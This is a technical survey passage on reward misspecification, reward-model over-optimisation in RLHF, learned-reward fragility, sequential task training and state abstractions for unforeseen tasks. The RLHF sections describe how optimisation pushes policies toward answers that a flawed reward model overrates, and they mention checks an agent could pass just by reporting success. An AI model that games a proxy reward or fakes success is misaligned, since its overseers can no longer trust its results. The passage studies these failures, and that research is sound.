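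The paper also proves that if two reward functions are not hackable on the set of all stationary policies, they must rank those policies identically, unless one of them rates every policy the same. So if a new action makes the two rankings differ at all, they will put some pair of policies in opposite orders. This does no harm if the agent would never learn either policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the definition is strict, and when they apply it to their repaired rewards, they compare only two policies, the newly trained one and the reference.

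More precise control of an old action can also expose a gap between the training reward and the true reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control cars in simulated traffic and rounded each acceleration to a multiple of a fixed step. As they made the step smaller, the training reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. Enlarging the agents' networks, another way to make them more capable, lowered the true reward for only five of the nine flawed reward functions studied.

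A cautious robot using inverse reward design would avoid the new action, but it might be just as likely to avoid emptying its bin into the dustbin, which is presumably what the upgrade was for.

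## Preference-trained reward models after the policy or the task changes

Nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful email, so developers of language models often fit the reward function to human judgements. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a neural network to predict their choices. As with rewards inferred from demonstrations, the data come from one setting, but developers use the reward in others.

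A reward model trained on human preferences can become unreliable when the policy or the task changes. As the language model trains, its answers stop resembling the ones people compared to train the reward model. When the language model moves to a new task, the prompts change, and often the criteria for a good answer change too.

### From comparisons to a reward

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a test of over 100 reward models, describe the usual method. The network gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂:

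P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

Training minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

L = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose a person prefers answer A to answer B.

| Score of A | Score of B | Probability of preferring A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The loss is high when the network scores the preferred answer below the other one, and it keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead grows. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. The comparisons therefore do not determine whether a score of 5 on one task is better than a score of 3 on another.

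The developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning, usually with PPO. The prompt plays the part of the state and the answer that of the action. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy before this training. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as before loses 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved. The whole procedure goes by the name RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

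### Why errors grow during training

Even if a reward model correctly scores almost every answer the starting policy gives, training the policy with it can still ruin the policy. Suppose the starting policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt.

| Answer | Share at the start | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Odd | 0.1% | 3 | −3 |

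A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 answers, so only about two would be odd, too few to correct the score. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer with probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), so a smaller β allows stronger optimisation.

| β | Odd answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
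| 0.5 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 2.71 | −2.42 |

Mild optimisation against a reward model mostly replaces poor answers with good ones, so the true value rises. Stronger optimisation favours unusual answers, and the true value collapses while the reward model's score keeps rising, which is called reward-model over-optimisation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with showing that optimising an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger reward model.

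A reward model can be a poor match for a policy even before training changes the policy. Malik and colleagues found that results can get much worse if the two are built from different base models. The reward model with the highest benchmark score may therefore be a bad choice for a particular policy.

### A reward that could not train a second agent

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of whether a learned reward is useful without the policy trained alongside it. In a repeating cycle, a simulated agent, the "sampler", acted in the environment, a program compared clips of its behaviour, and the researchers trained the reward model on those comparisons and the sampler on the reward model. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent, the "relearner", from scratch. They judged both agents by the true reward,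 which the program had also used to compare the clips.

On the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward models and five relearners per model. Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners perform worse.

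The mix of clips may explain this result. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most comparisons were between two good clips. With 1 million, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that a relearner, which starts by flailing, gets poor guidance from a reward model trained on few clips of flailing. This matches what Luo and colleagues found with rewards inferred from demonstrations, where the final discriminators could no longer detect clumsy behaviour.

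A second experiment used a 20 × 20 grid, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, in which the agent earned reward for staying in one half. The samplers stayed in that half, so few comparisons covered the other, and the network wrongly gave some squares there high scores. Some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' results hardly changed, so evaluating only the samplers would not have revealed the difference.

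The environments and their true rewards were simple. In a smaller grid, extra practice for the sampler did not harm the relearners. But the test applies to any learned reward. It involves freezing the reward, training a new agent on it, and observing what the agent does.

### Repeating the comparisons

The common remedy for over-optimisation is to repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of this with small language models, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models that mostly had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people, so the researchers could measure the "true" score exactly. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

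In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even at that distance, provided that each round began from the starting policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, but it takes more computation each round.

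Policies that continued from the previous round did worse. If one had over-optimised early, later reward models could not correct it, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The most reliable method therefore keeps the data and discards the trained policy. This is a problem for continual learning, in which the agent is supposed to build on what it has learned.

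The researchers also tried using the lowest score each answer received from any round's reward model, a cautious approach similar to inverse reward design. This did much worse than pooling the comparisons when the reward models had 70 million parameters, but nearly as well when they had 160 million.

All four rounds drew their instructions from the same collection. The policy changed, but the task did not.

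### When the right ranking changes

A new task can reverse the correct ranking of two answers even before the policy has changed. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark, includes two definitions of armed robbery, one short and formal, the other long and casual. The formal one is better if the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and the casual one is better if it asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. If a reward model always scores the formal answer higher, training on the workshop prompt pushes the policy toward the worse answer from the first step. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct its direction.

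Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model in RewardBench 2, chose the right answer in 68% of RMGAP's pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model's performance can also be uneven within RewardBench 2. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each of two models picked the one correct answer out of four, where guessing would give 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge.

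| Domain | Skywork reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |

These gaps show that a reward model's good result on one kind of task is weak evidence about how it will do on another. They do not prove that the reward models had too little training data in the domains where they scored lower, because some of those domains may be harder.

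*Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared reward models on pieces of creative writing that differed in appeal but not in objective quality. Standard reward models, which output only a score, were right 52.7% of the time, while generative reward models, which write out their reasoning first, were right 81.8% of the time. Individual models' accuracy ranged from 18.2% to 92% depending on the genre. An accuracy of 18% is worse than guessing, and training on such a reward would steer the policy away from what readers like.

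Studies rarely measure the effects of changed answers and changed prompts together. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes one that did. The reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar material, 65.7% after the researchers replaced some words in the answers at random, and 70.3% after they translated the prompts into other languages. The smaller drop for translated prompts may understate the effect of a new task, because translation keeps the same standard for a good answer, whereas a new task may replace it. Replacing words at random is also a mild test of changed answers, because an optimised policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates.

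Training a reward model on several domains at once is one way to prepare it for new tasks, but the domains can interfere with each other. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains a specialist for each of three domains and then combines them in one model. On a chat test outside those domains, the combined model was 61.0% accurate, compared with 59.4% before this training and 58.1% after ordinary training on a mix of the domains. Mixed training did better on one creative writing test, with 67.7% against 65.0%. Neither approach helped much on unfamiliar tasks.

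### Training on one task after another

Developers can also train the language model on one kind of task at a time, each with its own reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts with human preferences and instruction-following and ends with mathematics, programming and software engineering. The paper argues that reinforcement learning limits forgetting because the model trains on answers it generates itself, so old knowledge that still earns reward tends to survive. *RL's Razor* (2025) supports this. With only a reward for success and no KL penalty, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training on example answers, and under either method, the KL divergence from the original model predicted how much the model forgot.

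That protection weakens when the rewards conflict. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives the example of one task that rewards concise answers and another that rewards detailed, step-by-step reasoning, and notes that the risk is greatest when the prompts are similar. Kessler and colleagues studied this interference in agents that receive the same observations in two tasks with opposite rewards. Nemotron-Cascade's developers reduced it by removing mathematics and programming prompts from the preference stage, which they could do only because they knew which tasks were coming.

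*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained a model on chat and mathematics, one after the other. Training on the second domain lowered performance on the first. Training on the first could also limit how much the model gained from the second, which would not show up in a measure of forgetting. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), by contrast, language-model agents largely kept their earlier skills. An agent trained on WebShop, a simulated online shop, later scored 82.5 on the text game TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for an agent trained on TextCraft alone.

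*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found with several social tasks, including bargaining, that whether one task helps or harms another can depend on which comes first. The best order can also change. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) had to abandon its predecessor's order after its developers improved the training data and made the tasks more complex. It also reports a conflict between following instructions strictly and pleasing human judges. Developers therefore tune the order for a particular model and a known list of tasks.

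### Changing the policy, the reward and the tasks together

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, let all three change during training. They tested the system on computer use (OSWorld), a text-based household game (ALFWorld) and programming. In the first two, a language model acts as the reward model. It evaluates every step of an attempt m = 3 times, and each evaluation Sᵢⱼ is either 1 or −1. The policy's reward for step i is

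Rᵢ = O + (λ/m) Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

where O is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, according to an automatic check. The reward model trains at the same time, and evaluation j earns the reward Rᵢ × Sᵢⱼ.

Suppose an attempt fails, and the three evaluations of one step are 1, 1 and −1. With λ = 1, the default, the step's reward is −1 + 1/3 = −0.67. The two favourable evaluations earn −0.67 each and the unfavourable one earns 0.67, so the reward model learns to match the outcome even though most of its evaluations were favourable. If λ is large, the majority can outweigh the outcome. With λ = 4, the step's reward is −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, so training reinforces the reward model's favourable evaluations even though the attempt failed.

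Even with λ = 1, training leaves some errors uncorrected. It compares the three evaluations of a step with each other, so if all three make the same mistake, it has no difference to learn from. The outcome is also only a rough measure of single steps, since a failed attempt may contain many good ones.

Another language model rewrites a task to be harder if the policy succeeds on more than 80% of attempts, and easier if it succeeds on fewer than 20%. It uses the reward model's record of the policy's errors to guide the changes. In ALFWorld, it changed the task of putting a clean potato in the microwave to putting a clean cup there, and the success rate rose from 12.5% to 50%. The system accepts a harder version only if the success rate falls but not below 20%, and an easier version only if the rate rises but not above 80%.

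The researchers added the components one at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent. "New" tasks were held out of training.

| What changed in training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | OSWorld, familiar | OSWorld, new | LiveBench programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0 | 44.9 | 40.4 | 16.1 | 31.3 |
| Policy | 51.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 19.8 | 38.8 |
| Policy and reward model | 55.6 | 61.8 | 49.6 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
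| Policy, reward model and tasks | 60.2 | 63.6 | 52.1 | 21.3 | 43.2 |

Every addition helped, but training the policy alone accounts for most of the gain on new tasks (14.4 of 18.7 points in ALFWorld and 3.7 of 5.2 in OSWorld). The reward model improved only modestly at predicting outcomes, from 59.6% to 62.5% in ALFWorld and from 55.2% to 60.4% in OSWorld. The new tasks come from the same benchmarks and have the same kind of automatic check, so these results don't show whether the reward model would work where no check exists.

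A separate test in ALFWorld varied λ, once in the reward model's training and once in the policy's.

| λ | Reward model: accuracy on steps | Reward model: accuracy on outcomes | Policy: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 51.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 55.5 | 62.4 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 53.3 |

Giving more weight to the reward model's own evaluations made the model better at judging single steps, measured against a stronger language model, but slightly worse at predicting whether the attempt would succeed. The policy performed best at an intermediate weight.

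### What holds the reward in place

In RLAnything, the automatic check of the outcome keeps the reward tied to the task. Wang and colleagues also found that a policy trained only on the improved reward model's step evaluations did better than one trained only on outcomes. This is encouraging for tasks without an automatic check, but that reward model had learned from checked outcomes. The experiment doesn't show that a reward model could stay accurate without ever having had such checks, or if the policy optimised against it for much longer.

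The check also limits how much the tasks can change. In OSWorld, the system could add or remove hints freely because the goal stayed the same. A different goal needed a new checking program, and the researchers prepared these in advance for variants of 47 of the 230 training tasks. For programming, a language model wrote the new tasks together with their tests. A stronger model solved 94.2% of the accepted tasks at least once in 16 tries, which suggests that most were sound. But solving a task meant passing the same generated tests, so a task could still count as solved if its tests contained a wrong requirement.

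Such tests, called unit tests, run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They check the code exactly on those inputs but don't show whether it works on others. RLAnything also trained a model to write unit tests. After training, 78.9% of its tests for LiveBench problems were correct, but only 48.5% both were correct and rejected every faulty solution in the evaluation.

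When a program can check whether an answer is correct, it can be far more accurate than a learned reward model. For example, one of RewardBench 2's precise instructions is to answer without the letter u. A short program can test this perfectly, while the best reward model in the ranking found the right answer to such questions only 66.3% of the time. However, a blank answer would also pass the program's test. Malik and colleagues used checking programs to label these answers, then read each example to check that following the instruction had not spoiled the answer. They also checked every mathematics question by hand, because programs that extract the final answer from a solution often make mistakes.

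Every new task needs its own checker. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gives agents chains of tasks in web apps, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a particular message, and doesn't reset the app between tasks. Each step has a program that inspects the app, so an agent can't pass just by reporting success. A program that confirms the label's new name doesn't check whether the right message has the label.

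*State2State* (2026) avoids writing a checker for each task. It lets an agent explore an environment, picks states from that exploration as goals, and rewards the agent for reaching them again. A single rule that compares the final state with the goal covers every task in that environment. Because the goals reflect what is possible rather than what people want, a second stage of training uses tasks that people specify. Comparing states could confirm that an email was sent, but not that it was tactful.

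## Whether one abstraction can serve tasks nobody has foreseen

A reward for reaching a goal state can depend only on what the description of the state includes. Nolle and colleagues asked how designers can describe an environment so that the description suits every later task, including unforeseen ones. If the description leaves anything out, it will fail for some possible task that depends on the missing detail. Researchers have therefore looked for descriptions that suit most tasks or tasks of a certain kind, or that the agent can revise.

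### Criteria for merging states

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s). It merges states s₁ and s₂ if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), so an agent that receives only the abstract state can't tell them apart. For example, a cleaning robot with only a bumper sensor can't tell the hall from the nursery. Merging speeds up learning because what the agent learns in one state also applies in the other.

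In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare five criteria for deciding which states to merge. Each criterion after the first permits more merging than the one above it in the table.

| What merged states must share | Planning with merged states | Q-learning with merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| Q-values under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
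| Optimal Q-values | Optimal | Optimal |
| Optimal action and its value | Optimal | Values may not settle, but the best-looking actions are optimal |
| Optimal action only | Can fail | Can fail |

Two states share transitions if each action has the same probability of leading to any given abstract state.

Merging states that share only an optimal action can lead an agent to choose the wrong action elsewhere. Suppose an agent can go up, for a reward of −1, to a state worth 10, or down, for a reward of 0, to a state worth 2. The same action is optimal in both of those states, so the last criterion merges them. If the merged state gets their average value of 6 and γ is 0.9, the agent values going up at −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4 and going down at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so it goes down. The true values are 8 for going up and 1.8 for going down. The optimal policy is still available to the agent, and Walsh and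 colleagues note that methods that search directly for a good policy may find it.

### When the reward changes

All five criteria depend on the rewards of a particular task. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) studies how to choose a few yes-or-no features for an agent to observe. In one example, four numbered squares form a ring, and the agent can move left, right or stay. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins on square 1 or 3. An agent that observes only whether its square is even does better than one that observes only whether it is on square 3.

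The even-or-odd feature meets the strictest criterion in this task, because squares 1 and 3 have the same rewards and both have even-numbered neighbours. But if square 1 no longer gives a reward, the ranking of the two features reverses. The table gives the best average return from a random starting square, with γ = 0.9.

| What the agent observes | Squares 1 and 3 pay | Only square 3 pays |
|---|---|---|
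| Whether the square is even | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Whether it is square 3 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| The exact square | 9.5 | 9.0 |

If the reward had moved to squares 2 and 4 instead, the even-or-odd feature would still have been enough. In general, an abstraction that merges states by their rewards and transitions still works after the reward changes if the new reward is the same for all states merged together.

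The four weaker criteria can fail even when the reward changes outside the states they merged. Suppose a delivery robot has to turn left or right at one of two junctions. Turning right earns 5 at either junction. Turning left at junction 2 earns 9 immediately, while turning left at junction 1 leads to a loading bay that pays 10 on the next step, which is also worth 9 after discounting. Each action has the same Q-value at both junctions, so the four weaker criteria merge them. If the bay closes and pays nothing, the robot should turn right at junction 1 and left at junction 2, but it can't tell which junction it is at. The strictest criterion would have kept the junctions separate because turning left leads to a different place from each.

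Preserving an environment's dynamics does not ensure that an abstraction will suit later tasks. Merging all states into one preserves the dynamics trivially, since every action leads from that state back to itself. In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) therefore also require an abstraction to preserve the environment's outputs, such as observations or rewards, which they describe as a strong requirement. An abstraction that meets it is safe to use with any later reward that depends only on the preserved outputs and the action, but the designer still has to choose which outputs to preserve.

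In practice, Q-values rarely match exactly, so designers merge states whose optimal Q-values differ by at most some small ε. Raman and colleagues cite a bound on the resulting loss of value:

V*(s) − V^φ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

V* is the optimal value, and V^φ is the value the agent achieves with merged states. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 10, the highest value any policy could achieve if rewards lie between 0 and 1. ε must be much smaller than 0.05 to give a useful guarantee, and it holds only for the task in which the designer measured it. In the ring, ε for the even-or-odd feature rises from 0 to 2.7 when square 1 stops giving a reward.

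### A task that defeats any merging

Suppose an abstraction merges states s₁ and s₂. Define a task in which action a earns 0 in s₁, action b earns 0 in s₂, and any other choice in those two states earns −1. All other rewards are 0. An agent that sees the exact state can earn 0 on every step.

An agent that sees only the merged state must choose a with the same probability p in both states, and b with the same probability q. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this holds for every policy based on merged states. If episodes start in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, the expected reward on the first step is

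−½(1 − p) − ½(1 − q) = −1 + (p + q)/2

Since p + q cannot exceed 1, this is at most −½, so no policy available to the agent is optimal. Such a task exists for any pair of merged states. An abstraction that suits every reward must therefore keep all these states separate, which means it doesn't simplify anything.

The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The agent can't avoid either state. If it could stay away from s₂, it could always choose a and lose nothing.
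- Later rewards may treat the two states differently. If every reward depended only on what the agent observes, this task could not arise.
- The abstraction stays fixed.
- The agent has no memory.

An agent can use memory to tell merged states apart. In an example from Vereecken and colleagues, an agent's first action takes it to one of two states that the abstraction merges. Taking action a next earns 0 in one state and 1 in the other, and an agent that remembers its first action knows which state it is in. Remembering past rewards can also help. An agent that stays in s₁ for several steps can try action b, receive a reward of −1 and switch to action a.

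However, memory does not help on the first step of an episode, when the agent has nothing to remember yet. Limited memory also does not help when two histories lead to different states but leave the agent's memory the same.

This worst-case result shows that some task causes trouble, but people may never want the agent to do that task. Many merged states differ only in ways that nobody will ever care about. Still, the tasks that cause trouble can be ordinary requests, such as keeping a robot out of the nursery.

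### Abstractions for most tasks

A less demanding goal is an abstraction that works for most tasks from a known distribution. Walsh and colleagues' algorithm solves a sample of tasks, identifies the features each one needs, and keeps any feature needed by at least one. If the algorithm samples enough tasks and uses any of the first four criteria, the optimal policy for a new task's merged states is also optimal for the task itself. Walsh and colleagues warn that the algorithm may drop a feature the new task needs if the sample is small or the task is rare.

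*State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, 2018) describes "PAC" (probably approximately correct) abstractions, which depend explicitly on the distribution of tasks. They are meant to merge two states if a chosen criterion holds for them in at least a fraction 1 − δ of tasks. With δ = 0.05, two states can be merged even if they differ in an important way in one task out of 20.

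The agent has to estimate that share from tasks it has solved. *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives a number of tasks that is enough. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives a rough idea of the scale. To estimate a share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 740 solved tasks are enough. For the same accuracy and confidence across all pairs among 100 states at once, about 2,400 are enough.

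The tolerance also applies to each pair of states separately. If an abstraction merges 20 pairs and each fails independently in 5% of tasks, at least one pair fails in 64% of tasks. A failure may not matter if the agent rarely visits those states. But Abel and colleagues also found pathological cases in which state abstractions made performance worse.

An unforeseen task may be a rare one from the same distribution, and it can then be among the small share of tasks on which the abstraction is allowed to fail. If the task comes from outside the distribution, the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, a robot that learned from 2,400 households, none with a nursery, could have strong statistical grounds for merging a nursery with the hall.

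### Rewards built from chosen features

Successor features restrict the rewards instead of the tasks' probabilities. Vereecken and colleagues credit the method to Barreto and colleagues, who designed it for tasks with the same dynamics and different rewards. It assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance:

r(s, a, s′) = w · σ(s, a, s′)

Here σ lists the features of a step, such as whether the agent has entered a green or a red square, and w gives their weights in the current task. For each policy π, the agent learns how much of each feature it can expect to collect, discounted over time. These totals are the successor features ψ, and the Q-value of an action under any weights is

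Q^π(s, a) = w · ψ^π(s, a)

Suppose an agent has learned two routes to a green square, with γ = 0.9. The left route enters a red square on the first step and the green square on the second, so its successor features are 0.9 for green and 1 for red. The right route reaches the green square on the fourth step and avoids red, so its successor features are 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for green and 0 for red. Vereecken and colleagues describe two tasks that reward green with 10. One penalises red by 10 and the other by 1.

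| Weights (green, red) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 10, −10 | −1 | 7.3 |
| 10, −1 | 8 | 7.3 |

The agent can switch to the better route as soon as it knows the new weights, without further training.

Suppose a third task keeps the first pair of weights but also subtracts 20 for entering a blue square, and the right-hand route enters one on its second step. The true value of going right is then 7.3 − 0.9 × 20 = −10.7, so the agent should go left. Its features don't include blue, so it still calculates 7.3 and goes right. Changing the weights for green and red can't fix this in general, because two routes may have the same amounts of green and red and differ only in blue.

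The method also can't represent a reward for visiting red before green, because the order of visits can't be written as a weighted sum over separate steps. Even for rewards the method can represent, the agent knows the successor features only of policies it has already learned. It can choose among those policies for a new task, but the best policy may be one it has never tried.

### A shared model of the dynamics

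Liu and colleagues train one model of the dynamics, or world model, for all tasks, so they don't need to choose reward features. An agent with an accurate model can plan for any reward that can be computed from the predicted states, including one that depends on the order of events if the state records that order. Their agent samples many sequences of actions, simulates them with the model and adds up the rewards for each. It then samples more sequences similar to the best ones, takes the first action of the best sequence it finds, and replans.

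They prove that the model's total prediction loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows only in proportion to

√(K² D log T)

where T is the number of steps, D the number of features in the model and K the number that each input activates. The extra loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero, even though the tasks keep changing.

This guarantee is strong against forgetting but weaker against unforeseen tasks, because it compares the model only with others that use the same inputs and features. If the state leaves out the nursery, the best such model leaves it out too. The proof also assumes that new inputs stay close to earlier ones, within a distance that shrinks as the agent gains experience. A new task could break this assumption by taking the agent somewhere unfamiliar.

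The state also has to mean the same thing in every task, so Liu and colleagues built all six of their tasks into one scene. A designer who doesn't know the later tasks can't design a shared scene for them.

### Skills that use less information

An agent can also use an abstraction for part of its behaviour and keep the full state for the rest. Vereecken and colleagues do this with skills, short routines that the agent can start like a single action. Their paper appeared in 2026, but they did the research between 2018 and 2021.

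A skill receives predictions of the outcomes of every possible sequence of k actions. Outcomes are events that matter for reward, such as picking up wood. The skill cannot distinguish states with the same predictions, even if they belong to different tasks. Across 660 generated tiny grid tasks with 2,544 states in total, predictions for sequences of up to six actions reduced the states to 370 distinct situations, but required 5,460 predictions per state. Limiting the sequences to three actions gave only 217 situations, because it merged some states that differed in important ways.

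They tested the skills in Craftworld, where an agent collects wood and stone and makes a hammer. For each of 100 layouts, they learned skills from one demonstration in each of the other 99, then measured how fast an agent with those skills learned in the held-out layout. Agents learned faster with the skills than without them at every k from 1 to 4. Skills with k = 3 worked best, and those with k = 4 did worse, perhaps because the extra detail required more demonstrations.

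In Lightworld, an agent has to get through a series of rooms, some with locked doors. The skills made no difference with two rooms but helped a lot with five. They also did better than skills based on sensors that experts had designed for this environment. In larger tasks, skills learned only in two-room tasks worked almost as well as skills learned in the larger tasks.

The merged-state argument doesn't limit this agent in the same way, because the policy that chooses between skills and ordinary actions receives the exact state. If a skill treats two states alike but the task requires different actions in them, the agent can stop using the skill there. However, the agent has to learn this top-level policy from scratch for each task.

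The experiments gave the skills perfect predictions of future outcomes, which a real agent would have to learn. The researchers also chose the outcomes. In Craftworld, the outcomes were changes in the amounts of wood, stone, handles, hammer heads and hammers, so a task about avoiding water would need a new outcome.

### Revising what to represent

All these abstractions stay fixed while the agent works on a new task. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, ask how an agent could decide for itself what to add to or remove from its description of the world. Their agent carries a library of useful concepts from one environment to the next, whereas LIMEN, which also searches for observations, designs them for one task at a time.

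They judge possible changes by "representational empowerment", which measures how much control the agent has over its own future representations:

max I(U; Z_T | Z₀ = z)

Here U is a sequence of edits, z is the current representation, and Z_T is the representation after T edits. The mutual information I measures how much Z_T depends on the choice of U, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing edits at random. The empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits if four possible edits reliably lead to four different representations, and 0 if all four lead to the same one.

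A useless edit also produces a different representation, so in practice the researchers count only differences that change which goals the agent can achieve. If there are too many possible edits to compare them all, they score a candidate concept σ by testing it on sample goals:

V(σ) = q Σ [p(g | M + σ) − p(g | M)] − λc

The sum runs over goals g that σ might unlock. M is the agent's current model, p the success rate, q the estimated probability that the concept is valid, and λc a penalty for its complexity. Suppose q = 0.9 and λc = 0.5. If a concept for fetching a key raises success on two goals from 0 to 0.8 and 0.6, it scores 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.76, and the agent keeps it. If a concept for picking up an object at one particular spot raises success on one goal from 0 to 0.5, it scores −0.05, and the agent drops it.

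Dai and colleagues first tested whether people choose representations in this way. They asked 70 participants to work out hidden causal rules linking the temperature, colour and weight of several flasks. At each step, participants chose coarse, medium or fine measurements, with finer ones being noisier. They chose medium 43% of the time, and that share rose from 35% to 46% over the four tasks. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than the alternatives. People who used medium measurements more often achieved more goals, but the correlation was only 0.24.

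The researchers ran a more direct test with simulated agents, scoring how accurately the agents recovered the causal links in new tasks, where 1 is perfect. The best agent, which scored 0.70, used representational empowerment to choose the level of detail and ordinary empowerment, a measure of control over the environment, to choose experiments. Choosing the level of detail at random lowered the score to 0.38, while choosing experiments at random lowered it only to 0.51.

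In the third test, a language model generated concepts for two kinds of grid game, BabyAI, which involves keys, doors and objects, and Zelda, which involves monsters. For comparison, a "hoarder" agent kept every concept that worked reliably. The table gives percentage success rates with the library frozen, averaged over three runs.

| Game and test | Selective agent | Hoarder |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, next environment | 51 | 20 |
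| BabyAI, earlier environments | 61 | 24 |
| BabyAI, held-out environments | 47 | 3 |
| Zelda, next environment | 24 | 7 |
| Zelda, earlier environments | 51 | 12 |
| Zelda, held-out environments | 48 | 6 |

Both agents used the same source of proposals, so the difference comes from discarding concepts that worked but were too narrow. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that three runs and two simple games are not much evidence.

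One held-out BabyAI task required the agent to put one object next to another, and a third next to a fourth. Every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. The agent judges which concepts are worth representing by using sample goals, and these had all involved a single object or the agent's own state. A concept such as "next to" therefore could not earn a positive score even if the language model proposed it. The library was also frozen during the test, so the result doesn't show whether the agent could have added the concept after failing.

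### Learning after deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that an agent should keep learning after deployment if it still receives a reward signal. They draw on Javed and Sutton's Big World Hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it can represent. A finite agent therefore has to treat some different situations alike, and no training phase can prepare it for every situation.

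They list four ways the world changes for a deployed agent. Its own actions can alter the environment, as when recommendations change people's tastes. Outside conditions change with the seasons or as hardware wears out. People revise their goals. The agent also encounters situations that never came up in training.

In the merged-state argument, continued learning acts as a kind of memory. Suppose the agent alternates between 1,000 steps in s₁ and 1,000 steps in s₂. Any fixed policy without memory loses at least 1,000 points per 2,000-step cycle, while an agent that needs 20 steps to readjust after each switch loses at most about 40. If the states alternated at every step, slow adjustment would not help.

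Behdin and colleagues point to two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, learns from which suggestions they accept, and each cycle of deployment and data collection takes about two hours. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft uses reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers and updates its estimates as rides take place, which brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

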